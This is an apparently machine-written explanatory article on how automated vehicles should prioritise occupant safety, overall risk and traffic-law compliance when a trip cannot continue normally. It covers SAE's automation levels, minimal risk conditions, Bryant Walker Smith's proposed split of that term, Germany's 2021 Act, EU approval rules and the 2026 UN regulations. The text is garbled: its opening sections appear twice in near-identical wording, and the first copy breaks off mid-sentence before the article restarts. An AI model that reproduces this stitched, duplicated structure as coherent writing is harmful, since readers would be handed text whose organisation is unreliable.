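# Fallback priorities for automated vehicles in unanticipated situations: occupant safety, risk minimisation and legal compliance

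## What a fallback is and which priorities it can serve

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving in a vehicle while it is switched on. In a fallback, a person takes over the driving or the system stops the vehicle because the trip cannot or should not continue as normal. Engineers have to decide long beforehand which events should end a trip, where the vehicle should try to stop, and what it should prioritise on the way. The choice of priority is contested because protecting the occupants, keeping total harm low and obeying traffic law usually require the same manoeuvre but occasionally require different ones.

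### Who drives, and who takes over

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, in which SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the edition current from April 2021 to September 2026, defines the "dynamic driving task" as everything a driver does in real time: steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes choosing a destination or a departure time. The term "automated driving system" (ADS) covers only levels 3 to 5. A level 2 system is not an ADS because, although it steers and controls speed, a human driver must supervise it.

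An ADS at level 3 or 4 works only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its developer designed it for. One of SAE's examples is a feature that operates only on fully access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. Another is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

Levels 3 and 4 differ in who is responsible for the fallback. At level 3 it is a person, whom SAE calls the fallback-ready user. This person does not have to watch the road but must be able to drive, and must respond when the system issues an alert or when something has obviously gone wrong with the vehicle. The ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. Some level 3 systems can pull over on their own when there is a clear shoulder alongside, but they are still level 3 because they cannot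 do this everywhere in their ODD. SAE treats driving and performing the fallback as separate abilities, and a system may have only the first.

At level 4 the ADS must have both, and nobody in the vehicle has to do anything. The new edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) describes level 4 as automated driving with human driving "not needed to mitigate risk", and level 3 as automated driving with human driving needed after an alert or an evident malfunction.

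Level 4 is now easier to find on the road than Level 3, at least in some cities. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, uses the American company Waymo's robotaxis as the everyday example. The German carmakers that pioneered Level 3 are retreating from it. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is dropping its system from the revised 7 Series this year, and S&P Global's analysts expect Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS.

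When the ADS handles the fallback, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, a driving action that ends in a stopped state called the minimal risk condition. The UN rules of 2026 call this state a "mitigated" risk condition. In 2021, SAE described it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, uses nearly the same words but refers to a crash "or other loss".

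BSI gives two examples of how the right way to stop depends on circumstances. A car that develops a minor sensor fault on a motorway might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently to a halt and switch on its hazard lights. A low-speed city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances ahead, might stop at once where it is. If the responses were swapped, the car would be standing in fast traffic because of a small fault, and the shuttle would be moving to the kerb without a reliable view of people in front of it. The location matters because it affects how fast the traffic behind is moving, and the cause matters because it affects whether the vehicle can still sense its surroundings well enough to move. No single manoeuvre is a safe default, so designers have to supply an objective by which the system can choose among manoeuvres.

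### What sets off a fallback

Under SAE's definition, either a failure or an exit from the ODD can trigger a fallback. The failure can be in the ADS or elsewhere in the vehicle, but it must stop the system from driving reliably. An exit from the ODD occurs, for example, when a system designed for clear weather encounters fog. Standardland's *fallback*, an entry in a database of standards terms, gives the same two triggers.

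That definition does not cover a third kind of event, in which the vehicle is inside its ODD and every component works, but something happens for which the designers specified no response. In SAE's terms this is still "routine/normal" operation, which covers any driving inside the ODD without a system failure, including responses to urgent dangers.

SAE's own examples show that such events fit awkwardly into its categories. In one, a level 4 vehicle meets unannounced roadworks within its ODD and cannot find a way round, so it contacts a remote worker, who sends it a new path. In another, a level 4 vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, until a remote worker looks through the cameras and sees that it is an empty bag. SAE classes both as remote assistance, in which someone outside the vehicle advises it without steering, and does not describe either stop as a fallback.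 But SAE does count it as a fallback when a level 3 system in a traffic jam comes upon a crash scene and hands over to its user. For that example it refers the reader to a diagram of an ADS failure, although nothing in the car has broken.

The difference between the triggers matters in practice because engineers can, in principle, list every case of the first two. A vehicle has a finite number of parts, so engineers can go through them and decide what should happen if a radar, a computing module or the main power supply fails. The ODD is a list of conditions written by the developer, and the vehicle leaves it when one of them no longer holds. Both lists are finite, but neither is easy to write, because faults combine and the edge of an ODD can be blurry. SAE, for example, describes a system that needs visible lane lines but handles a short faded stretch by following its map and the car ahead,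 and requests help only when the lines vanish for longer.

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) describes the road in terms of an open world, in which developers cannot foresee every scenario or every reaction that a scenario will require. They can plan for roadworks, crash scenes and a mattress in the fast lane, but vehicles will still meet situations that nobody planned for. These situations can also be hard to detect. A failed radar usually produces an error signal, and a map shows where the operational design domain (ODD) ends, but an unfamiliar event may trigger no warning, and the system may mistake it for something ordinary and drive on.

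An engineer can write a specific response to a known fault, such as "if the forward lidar fails, stop", but can only give the system a general objective for events that nobody anticipated. The system must then work out its own response during the event, so the choice of objective affects the vehicle's behaviour most in these cases.

### Three objectives

A little notation makes the candidates easier to compare. Suppose the system has a set of manoeuvres open to it. For a manoeuvre $a$, let $p_i(a)$ be the probability that it injures person $i$, and $s_i(a)$ the severity of the injury. The expected harm of the manoeuvre is then

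$$R(a)=\sum_i p_i(a)\,s_i(a)$$

which is one way to write the usual engineering definition of risk, the probability of harm combined with its severity.

Risk minimisation means choosing the manoeuvre with the smallest $R(a)$, where the sum runs over everyone the manoeuvre could hurt. Passengers and pedestrians count equally, but the rule mainly benefits pedestrians and cyclists, who are easily hurt and had no say in how the car was programmed.

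Under occupant priority, the system first makes the people inside the vehicle as safe as it can, and only then reduces the risk to others. This serves whoever bought the car or hired the ride and, indirectly, the company that wants to sell to them.

A fallback that puts legal compliance first rules out every manoeuvre that would break a traffic rule before weighing harms. If no lawful way of continuing remains, the vehicle stops. Its beneficiaries are harder to identify. Other drivers benefit because they can predict a car that follows the rules. Lawmakers benefit because software teams don't reopen trade-offs the law has already settled. Manufacturers may also favour this priority because lawful conduct is easier to defend afterwards.

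The three priorities can require different actions, as a hypothetical case shows. A car is on a two-lane road with a solid centre line when scaffolding poles slide off the truck ahead. A heavy lorry follows close behind, a cyclist is riding on the shoulder, and the oncoming lane is empty as far as the sensors reach. A car that prioritises legal compliance would brake hard in its lane and risk being hit by the lorry. One that minimises overall risk would probably cross the solid line, accepting a small risk of a head-on collision. One that strictly prioritises its occupants might swerve onto the shoulder, because hitting the cyclist would endanger the occupants less than either alternative. Without the lorry or the cyclist, all three priorities would lead to the same response, either braking in lane or pulling over. The priorities therefore conflict only under particular conditions, and how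 often those occur is an empirical question.

Occupant priority is often called "driver safety", a phrase whose meaning changes with the level of automation. At level 3, the system must protect the person in the driver's seat but also depends on that person for the fallback, so protecting them includes giving them time to take over. In one of SAE's examples, a radar fails and the level 3 system prompts its user to take over, then keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down so that the handover is orderly. An abrupt swerve might seem better in theory but be worse if a startled user has to take over halfway through it.

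SAE classes everyone aboard as a passenger while a level 4 feature is on, even the person in the driver's seat. At level 4, "driver safety" therefore becomes the safety of whoever is aboard, and they may be unable to help or to understand what is going on. Sometimes nobody is aboard, as when a robotaxi is on its way to collect a customer. Occupant priority then gives no guidance, so a designer who adopts that rule needs another for the empty vehicle.

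### Minimal and acceptable

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued in a 2022 post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that SAE's definition of "minimal risk condition" leaves open which circumstances to take as given when judging whether risk is minimal. SAE lets the characteristics of the stop vary with the type and extent of the system failure. Smith proposed splitting the term in two. The attainable condition is the best that a particular automated driving system (ADS) can manage in its present state. The expected condition is what a working ADS ought to achieve, given the state of the rest of the vehicle and of the road.

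Three of Smith's cases show the difference between the attainable and the expected condition. If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, no ADS could get the vehicle to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both. The same is true when a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable to everyone. But if the vehicle hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane may be the best it can do. The expected condition is still stopping on the shoulder, because the vehicle can move, the road allows it, and only the ADS's limitation prevents it. Smith counts this as a system failure, even if no one is to blame.

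Smith pointed out that without this distinction, level 4 becomes a tautology. A system is level 4 if it can reach a minimal risk condition without human help. If that condition is whatever state the ADS can reach, then any system that reliably stops would qualify, even a crude one that can only halt in its lane, and level 3 would cease to exist. He wanted to require a stop outside the active lanes unless the surroundings or something in the vehicle other than the ADS prevented it, so that a poor ADS design would not lower the standard that applies to it. He conceded that the line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw, and asked which of the two a brake actuator belongs to.

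The argument seems right to me as far as the 2021 wording goes, and some invented numbers bring out why.

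## What a fallback is and which priorities it can serve

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving in a vehicle while the system is on. If a trip cannot or should not continue as normal, the fallback is that a person takes over the driving or the system brings the vehicle to a stop. Engineers have to decide long before the trip which events should end it, where the vehicle should try to stop, and what it should protect on the way there. The last decision is the contested one, because protecting the people inside, keeping the total harm low and obeying traffic law usually require the same manoeuvre but occasionally require different ones.

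### Who drives, and who takes over

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, in which SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. The edition current from April 2021 to September 2026, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines the "dynamic driving task" as everything a driver does in real time: steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. The task does not include choosing a destination or a departure time. The term "automated driving system" (ADS) covers only levels 3 to 5. A level 2 system is excluded because it steers and controls speed but leaves a human driver to supervise.

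An ADS at level 3 or 4 works only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its developer designed it for. One of SAE's examples is a feature for fully access-controlled freeways in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. Another is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

Levels 3 and 4 differ in who is responsible for the fallback. At level 3 it is a person, whom SAE calls the fallback-ready user. This person need not watch the road but must be able to drive, and must respond when the ADS issues an alert or when something has plainly gone wrong with the vehicle. The ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. Some level 3 systems can pull over by themselves if there is a clear shoulder alongside, but they remain level 3 because they cannot do this everywhere in their ODD. SAE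 treats driving and performing the fallback as separate abilities, and a system may drive well but be unable to end a trip safely without help.

At level 4 the ADS must be able to do both, and nobody in the vehicle has to do anything. The new edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) describes level 4 as automated driving with human driving "not needed to mitigate risk".

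*If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses the robotaxis of the American company Waymo as an everyday example of level 4. The German carmakers that adopted level 3 early are moving away from it. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is dropping its level 3 system from the revised 7 Series this year, and Mercedes-Benz will probably do the same with the S-Class and EQS.

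When the ADS handles the fallback, it performs a driving action called a minimal risk manoeuvre and ends in a stopped state called a minimal risk condition. (The UN rules of 2026 use the term "mitigated" risk condition.) SAE (2021) defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. BSI, the British standards body, uses nearly the same words in *Minimal risk condition* (2023), but refers to the risk of a collision "or other loss".

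BSI gives two examples of how the right way to stop depends on circumstances. A car that develops a minor sensor fault on a motorway might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently to a halt and switch on its hazard lights. A low-speed city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances ahead, might stop immediately where it is. Stopping immediately would leave the car standing in fast traffic because of a small fault, while pulling over would mean the shuttle moved towards the kerb without reliably detecting people in front of it. The choice depends on the vehicle's location, including how fast the traffic behind it is moving, and on whether the fault leaves it able to sense its surroundings well enough to move. Because no single manoeuvre can serve as the safe default, designers have to give the system an objective for choosing among manoeuvres.

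### What sets off a fallback

Under SAE's definition, a fallback is triggered when a failure in the ADS or elsewhere in the vehicle stops the system from driving reliably, or when the vehicle exits the ODD, for example when fog forms and the system is designed for clear weather. Standardland's *fallback*, an entry in a database of standards terms, includes the same two triggers.

That definition doesn't cover a third kind of event, in which the vehicle is inside its ODD and every component works, but something happens for which the designers specified no response. SAE still classes this as "routine/normal" operation, which covers any driving inside the ODD without a system failure, including responses to urgent dangers.

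SAE's own examples show that such events do not fit neatly into its categories. In one, a level 4 vehicle meets unannounced roadworks within its ODD and cannot find a way round, so it contacts a person elsewhere, who sends it a new path. In another, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, until a remote worker looks through the cameras and sees an empty bag. SAE classes both as remote assistance, in which someone outside the vehicle advises it but does not steer it, and does not describe either stop as a fallback. Yet SAE does count it as a fallback when a level 3 system in a traffic jam comes upon a crash scene and hands over to its user. Nothing in the car has broken, but SAE refers the reader to a diagram of an ADS failure.

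The distinction matters in practice because engineers can, in principle, list every fault and every ODD exit. A vehicle has a finite number of parts, so engineers can go through them and decide what should happen if a radar, a computing module or the main power supply fails. The developer also writes the ODD specification, so leaving the ODD means that some item in that specification is no longer true. Both lists are finite but hard to compile, because faults combine and the edge of an ODD can be blurry. SAE, for example, describes a system that needs visible lane lines but can handle a short faded stretch by other means, such as its map or the car ahead, and requests help only when the lines disappear for longer.

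*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) describes automated vehicles as operating in a practically open world, where developers cannot foresee every scenario or every reaction it will require. Developers can plan for roadworks, crash scenes and a mattress in the fast lane, but vehicles will still meet situations that nobody planned for. The system may also fail to recognise these situations. A failed radar usually produces an error signal, and a map shows where the operational design domain (ODD) ends, but the system may mistake a strange event for an ordinary one and drive on.

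An engineer can write a specific response to a known fault, such as "if the forward lidar fails, stop". For an event that nobody anticipated, the engineer can only give the system a general objective and leave it to work out the response. The choice of objective most affects what the vehicle does in these unanticipated events.

### Three objectives

A little notation makes the candidates easier to compare. Suppose the system has a set of manoeuvres open to it. For a manoeuvre $a$, let $p_i(a)$ be the probability that it injures person $i$, and $s_i(a)$ the severity of the injury. The expected harm of the manoeuvre is then

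$$R(a)=\sum_i p_i(a)\,s_i(a)$$

which is one way to write the usual engineering definition of risk, the probability of harm combined with its severity.

Risk minimisation means choosing the manoeuvre with the smallest $R(a)$, where the sum includes everyone the manoeuvre could hurt and counts passengers and pedestrians equally. Compared with a rule that puts occupants first, it mostly benefits pedestrians and cyclists, who are easily hurt and had no say in the car's programming.

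Under occupant priority, the system first makes the people inside the vehicle as safe as it can, and only then reduces the risk to others. This serves whoever bought the car or hired the ride and, indirectly, the company that wants to sell to them.

Under legal priority, the vehicle rules out every manoeuvre that would break a traffic rule before it compares harms, and it stops if no lawful way of continuing remains. The beneficiaries are harder to identify, but they include other drivers, who can predict a car that keeps to the rules, and lawmakers, whose trade-offs a software team cannot reopen. Manufacturers may also prefer this priority because lawful conduct is easier to defend afterwards.

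An invented case shows how the three priorities can lead to different manoeuvres. A car is on a two-lane road with a solid centre line when scaffolding poles slide off the truck ahead. A heavy lorry follows close behind, a cyclist is riding on the shoulder, and the oncoming lane is empty as far as the sensors reach. Legal priority keeps the car in its lane, braking hard in front of the lorry. Risk minimisation probably takes it over the solid line, at a small risk of a head-on collision. Occupant priority, followed strictly, might take it onto the shoulder, because hitting a cyclist endangers the people in the car less than the alternatives do. Without the lorry and the cyclist, the conflict largely disappears, and the car brakes and pulls over if it can. How often such conflicts occur is an empirical question.

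Occupant priority is often called "driver safety", but the meaning of that phrase depends on the level of automation. At level 3, the fallback depends on the person in the driver's seat, so protecting that person includes giving them time to take over. In one of SAE's examples, a radar fails in a level 3 system, which prompts its user to take over and keeps driving for several seconds at falling speed so that the handover is orderly. An abrupt swerve might seem safer in theory but be worse if it leaves a startled person in control partway through.

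At level 4, "driver safety" has to mean the safety of whoever is aboard, because SAE classes even the person in the driver's seat as a passenger while a level 4 feature is on. Those passengers may be unable to help or even to understand what is happening. When a robotaxi drives empty to collect a customer, there is no occupant to protect, so a designer who prioritises occupant safety needs another rule for that case.

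### Minimal and acceptable

In a 2022 post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued that SAE's definition of "minimal risk condition" is ambiguous about what the risk is minimal relative to. SAE lets the stop vary with the type and extent of the system failure. Smith proposed splitting the term in two. The attainable condition is the best that a particular ADS can achieve in its present state, and the expected condition is what a working ADS should achieve, given the state of the rest of the vehicle and the road.

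If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, perhaps no ADS could get the vehicle to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected. The same goes for a blizzard that makes a narrow road impassable to everyone. If the vehicle instead hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane may be the best it can do. The expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder, because the vehicle can move and the road allows it, and only the ADS is unable to get it there. On Smith's account the system has failed, even if no one is to blame.

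Without this distinction, Smith pointed out, level 4 becomes a tautology. A system is level 4 if it can reach a minimal risk condition without human help. If that condition is whatever state the ADS can reach, then any system that reliably stops, no matter where, would qualify, even a crude one that can only halt in its lane, and level 3 would cease to exist. Smith wanted a minimum requirement that the vehicle stop outside the active lanes unless the surroundings, or some part of the vehicle other than the ADS, prevent it. He conceded that the line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. For instance, it is not obvious which side a brake actuator falls on.

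The option with the least risk can still exceed an acceptable level of risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator tolerates a one in 10,000 chance of a serious crash per fallback. Stopping on the shoulder carries a chance of one in 100,000, and stopping in the lane one in 1,000. With working sensors, the vehicle stops on the shoulder, well within the limit. After the deer strike, it can only stop in the lane, so that is the minimal-risk option even though its risk is ten times the limit. Calling a risk minimal only compares it with the other available options, so somebody also has to set a threshold for acceptable risk.

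The standards bodies have not set a risk threshold. BSI's first version, from January 2020, described a state in which "the likelihood of a collision is minimised". By June, BSI had changed this to a stop made "to reduce the risk of a crash". This is a weaker requirement, since almost any stop reduces some risk compared with continuing to drive blind. SAE states that J3016 is a taxonomy and not a safety standard, so perhaps it should not be expected to set a threshold.

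Regulations do not use the terms "safety" and "risk" consistently. Nolte and colleagues compared UN, EU, German and British rules and found that some passages treat safety as the absence of any risk, while others treat it as the absence of unreasonable risk. The UN and EU texts take the second view and are mainly concerned with death and injury. Germany's implementing regulation uses both views. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 was the most consistent, though it does not explicitly define safety or risk. A developer cannot eliminate all risk, because every moving vehicle carries some, and extreme caution reduces the mobility that people wanted the vehicle for.

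The same paper raises the possibility that engineers could widen "harm" to include damage to other things people value, such as legality, which would blur the three objectives. Breaking a traffic rule would then count as a harm, and legal priority would become a weight within risk minimisation. Two companies that weight legality differently could both claim to minimise risk, even if only one allows its vehicles to cross the solid line.

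Work on the thresholds continues at the UN. SAE International's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only when analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it is one, which is nearly circular. A companion proposal on incident reporting, SAE International's *ADS* (2026), notes that manufacturers need not report when a vehicle reaches its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, and that the regulation does not define an unsafe place to stop.

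## What laws require when an automated vehicle cannot continue normally

Laws limit how manufacturers can choose between prioritising occupants, minimising risk and prioritising legal compliance. They exclude some options and, in places, rank these objectives, though the ranking depends on the situation. Germany's statute is unusually explicit. It requires a vehicle to stop if it could continue its trip only by breaking a traffic rule, and to protect human life before anything else if it cannot avoid causing some harm. A 2026 research paper of the Bundestag, the German parliament, describes Germany as a pioneer of legislation on automated driving.

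### The German Act of 2021

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act. It began as a government bill of March 2021, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), which gives official reasons for each clause. Parliament's transport committee then reworded several of the clauses on stopping, including whose safety a stop has to protect, as the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021) sets out. The Bundestag passed the bill with those changes on 20 May, according to its *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), so the original bill differs from the law on these points. The Act entered into force on 28 July 2021. The Library of Congress' *Germany*, an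 English summary, equates the vehicles the Act covers with SAE level 4.

A vehicle may drive without a driver only in an operating area that the authorities have approved, and only if a person outside it, called the "technical supervision", can switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres. The government insisted that this be a natural person so that a company's internal organisation could not interfere with the work. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly and may supervise several vehicles at once.

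Section 1e(2) lists ten things the vehicle's equipment must be able to do. Any order of priorities has to come from how the duties interact, because the numbering is not a ranking.

Number 2 opens with traffic law. The bill required the vehicle to "comply with" the rules addressed to drivers. The committee changed the verb to "correspond to" and explained that the vehicle's conduct must have an equivalent effect. This leaves some room where a rule assumes a human body, such as one telling drivers to look behind them, but hardly any where the rule's effect is plain, as at a red light. The Bundesregierung also explained that a spot where the vehicle cannot follow the rules cannot be part of its operating area, giving as examples level crossings without barriers and places where farm or forest tracks join the road. The priority of traffic law therefore takes effect partly before any trip begins,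 when the authorities approve the operating area.

The same number 2 requires a system for avoiding accidents, which must aim to avoid harm and reduce it. If the vehicle cannot avoid harming one thing or another, the system must take account of how important each is, and human life has the highest priority. A vehicle that must hit either a parked car or a pedestrian has to hit the parked car. If human lives are in danger whichever way it goes, the system may not weigh them further by personal characteristics, and the government's reasons name age, sex and physical or mental constitution. (The Library of Congress cites this rule as number 4 of the paragraph, but in the bill it is number 2, and the committee did not move it.)

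The government took these principles from the German Ethics Commission and tied them to the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and the right to life. It chose a general rule because a list of individual dilemmas would always have gaps. The general rule also has gaps, since it does not clearly forbid a manufacturer to favour the passengers. Being inside the vehicle is not obviously a personal characteristic like age or sex. The rule also does not settle whether two endangered people count for more than one.

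Number 3 requires the vehicle to put itself into a minimal risk condition if it could continue only by violating road traffic law. This trigger goes beyond SAE's two, because the vehicle may be working perfectly and be well inside its ODD. It makes stopping the default in many of the situations for which the designers specified no response.

The stop can be temporary, because number 4 requires the vehicle to propose manoeuvres for continuing and to send the supervisor enough data to judge them. The government's example is an obstacle in one lane of a two-lane road with a solid centre line. Human drivers check for oncoming traffic and go round it, whereas an automated vehicle stops behind it, proposes going round, and waits for the supervisor to approve.

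The bill required the supervisor to release the vehicle for a manoeuvre once the system had indicated it and the data allowed an assessment. The committee tightened this step, and under the final section 1f(2) the supervisor must first assess the manoeuvre and may release the vehicle only if carrying it out does not endanger traffic safety. The supervisor must also judge whether the manoeuvre is legal, because according to the German federal government the task includes approving manoeuvres that would normally break a rule but are permissible in the particular case, such as passing a crashed vehicle on the wrong side of the road.

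Section 1e(3) covers "other impairments" that the equipment cannot handle by itself. The supervisor may specify a manoeuvre, which the vehicle then carries out. The government expected this to apply where no specific requirements exist and the vehicle has already stopped safely but cannot decide whether a manoeuvre is allowed. Its examples were a traffic light stuck on red and a slow drive from the hard shoulder to the nearest lay-by so that passengers can get out. It excluded disturbances that arise and have to be resolved at short notice, which the vehicle must handle alone.

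Under number 5, the vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people in traffic or bystanders, the vehicle must refuse it and go to a minimal risk condition. When a traffic rule stops the vehicle, the supervisor can approve a way past the rule. Numbers 3 to 5 together therefore rank people's safety above the supervisor's decision, and the supervisor's decision above the vehicle's own reading of the rule.

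Numbers 7, 8 and 10 also lead to a minimal risk condition. Number 7 applies when the vehicle reaches its technical limits or the edge of its area, or develops a fault that impairs the driving function. Number 8 applies when someone switches the function off. After discussions with consumer advocates, the committee let passengers as well as the supervisor do this, and described it as an emergency stop that would make passengers feel safer. Number 10 applies when the radio link breaks or an intruder gains access to it.

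The bill defined the minimal risk condition as one meant to secure the greatest possible traffic safety "for other road users and third parties", which left out the vehicle's occupants. The committee added them when it rewrote the definition in section 1d(4). The vehicle must now stop in the safest possible place and switch on its hazard lights to ensure the greatest possible safety for occupants, other road users and third parties, with due regard to the traffic. The committee explained only that the change made the definition more specific.

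The final Act gives occupants no precedence and mentions them only alongside everyone else. In the same committee session, the Greens proposed a motion that would have obliged manufacturers to guarantee the best possible occupant safety, along with nine other demands. The committee rejected it, but the vote is weak evidence about that particular demand because much of the motion concerned liability and data protection. The Act has no formula for a case in which the safest place for the passengers is not the safest for a cyclist. A developer can read "greatest possible safety" for all three groups as an instruction to minimise the total expected harm $R(a)$, probably the most natural reading, though not the only one.

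The German federal government expected the vehicle's response, including how hard it brakes, to be proportionate to the fault. For instance, a vehicle nearing a system limit need not make an emergency stop but should stop at the next opportunity.

The Act is least clear about sudden emergencies. It does not settle whether the car in the scaffolding case may cross the solid line. Number 3 covers continuing a trip, but this car has two seconds to avoid a crash, too little time to consult a supervisor. Number 2 requires the manufacturer to respect traffic rules and to avoid harm, but does not state which takes priority. Because it also ranks human life highest among the interests at stake, the better reading seems to be that the car may cross the line, though the wording leaves room for the opposite view.

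The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance on the approval and operation of these vehicles, sets out the details. Parliament last amended it in May 2026. Section 1g of the Act also requires the vehicle's registered keeper to store data whenever the supervisor intervenes, whenever the vehicle swerves or makes an unplanned lane change, and after accidents and near misses. An authority can therefore check afterwards how a vehicle behaved when it had to depart from its plan.

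### The European Union's approval rules

The German government intended its Act as an interim measure until the EU had rules. The European Commission adopted these a year later in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The regulation sets the requirements an ADS must meet before an authority can approve it for sale in the EU. It covers passenger and goods vehicles in predefined areas or on fixed routes between hubs, and automated valet parking. Member states still set traffic law and decide where these vehicles may operate.

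The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The amendment behind it, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), mainly concerned parking and did not change the performance requirements in Annex II, so the 2022 clauses still apply. Approval for driverless vehicles had been limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. The amendment began to lift that limit for valet parking, which Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) describes as opening the way to mass production. A parking system may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path, a duty that would be hard to impose at motorway speeds.

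Many clauses of Annex II have a German counterpart. In ordinary driving, the ADS must give the highest priority to protecting human life (point 1.1.2) and comply with the traffic rules of the country it is in (point 1.3). In an emergency, it must brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and minimise the risks to its occupants and other road users (point 2.1.1). If it cannot avoid a risk to one life or another, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics (point 2.1.1.1).

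Point 2.1.1.2 of the European Commission's rules goes further than the German Act by providing that the protection of human life outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to the protection of life inside it. This rules out strict occupant priority, at least where lives are at stake. In the scaffolding example, the manufacturer could not program the car to swerve into the cyclist because that was slightly safer for the passengers. No clause expressly forbids ranking the passengers below the people outside, but a manufacturer that did so would still have to show that its vehicles were free of unreasonable risk to occupants. Point 2.1.2 adds that the avoidance strategy should take the vulnerability of road users into account, which favours pedestrians and cyclists without giving them a fixed weight.

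During a minimal risk manoeuvre, the ADS must aim to slow down at no more than 4 m/s² and to stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road (point 5.1). It may brake harder after a severe failure. At 4 m/s², a car needs about 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 96 metres from 100 km/h, so traffic behind has some time to react. The ADS must carry out this manoeuvre when it reaches the edge of its ODD (point 3.1.5) or when a failure prevents it from driving (point 4.1.2.2). It must also aim to do so after an accident, and passengers can request it.

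Annex II requires the ADS to obey traffic law but, unlike Germany's number 3, does not require a minimal risk manoeuvre when the ADS cannot continue lawfully. In practice, a vehicle with no lawful path will stop anyway, but the remote operator's powers then differ. Under the regulation, the operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes at standstill. The German government's reasons also describe a power to approve a manoeuvre that breaks a rule in the abstract, which the regulation does not give. Whether a vehicle stuck behind a broken-down van may cross a solid line to pass it therefore depends on national law.

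Unlike the standards bodies' definitions of a minimal risk condition, the regulation sets a threshold for acceptable risk. A risk is unreasonable if the overall level of risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation. This threshold is loose because it applies to the overall level of risk. A company whose vehicles rarely crash in normal driving could meet it with fallbacks that are fairly dangerous. The manufacturer also defines the acceptance criteria for the residual risk, although it must take into account any available data on accidents and on the performance of careful, competent drivers.

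### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. There are two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) falls under the 1958 Agreement, whose members mostly approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China.

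Neither text binds manufacturers as of autumn 2026. Under the 1958 Agreement, a new regulation enters into force about six months after the UN notifies the member countries, so Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the very end of 2026, and early 2027 is more likely. A global technical regulation never applies to companies directly. A country that votes for it must start its own adoption procedure, but may decide not to adopt it. At a session in January, the American representative announced that the United States would publish the draft for public comment, according to the negotiating record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

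The two texts require the ADS to avoid causing collisions, reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid, follow traffic rules and not disrupt traffic unreasonably. When it cannot continue, it must bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition". This is a weaker requirement than a "minimal" risk condition, because a manufacturer can show that it has mitigated a risk without showing that no other stop would have been safer. The new wording therefore avoids Bryant Walker Smith's objection to the older term. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists the fallback requirements among the last things to change before the vote.

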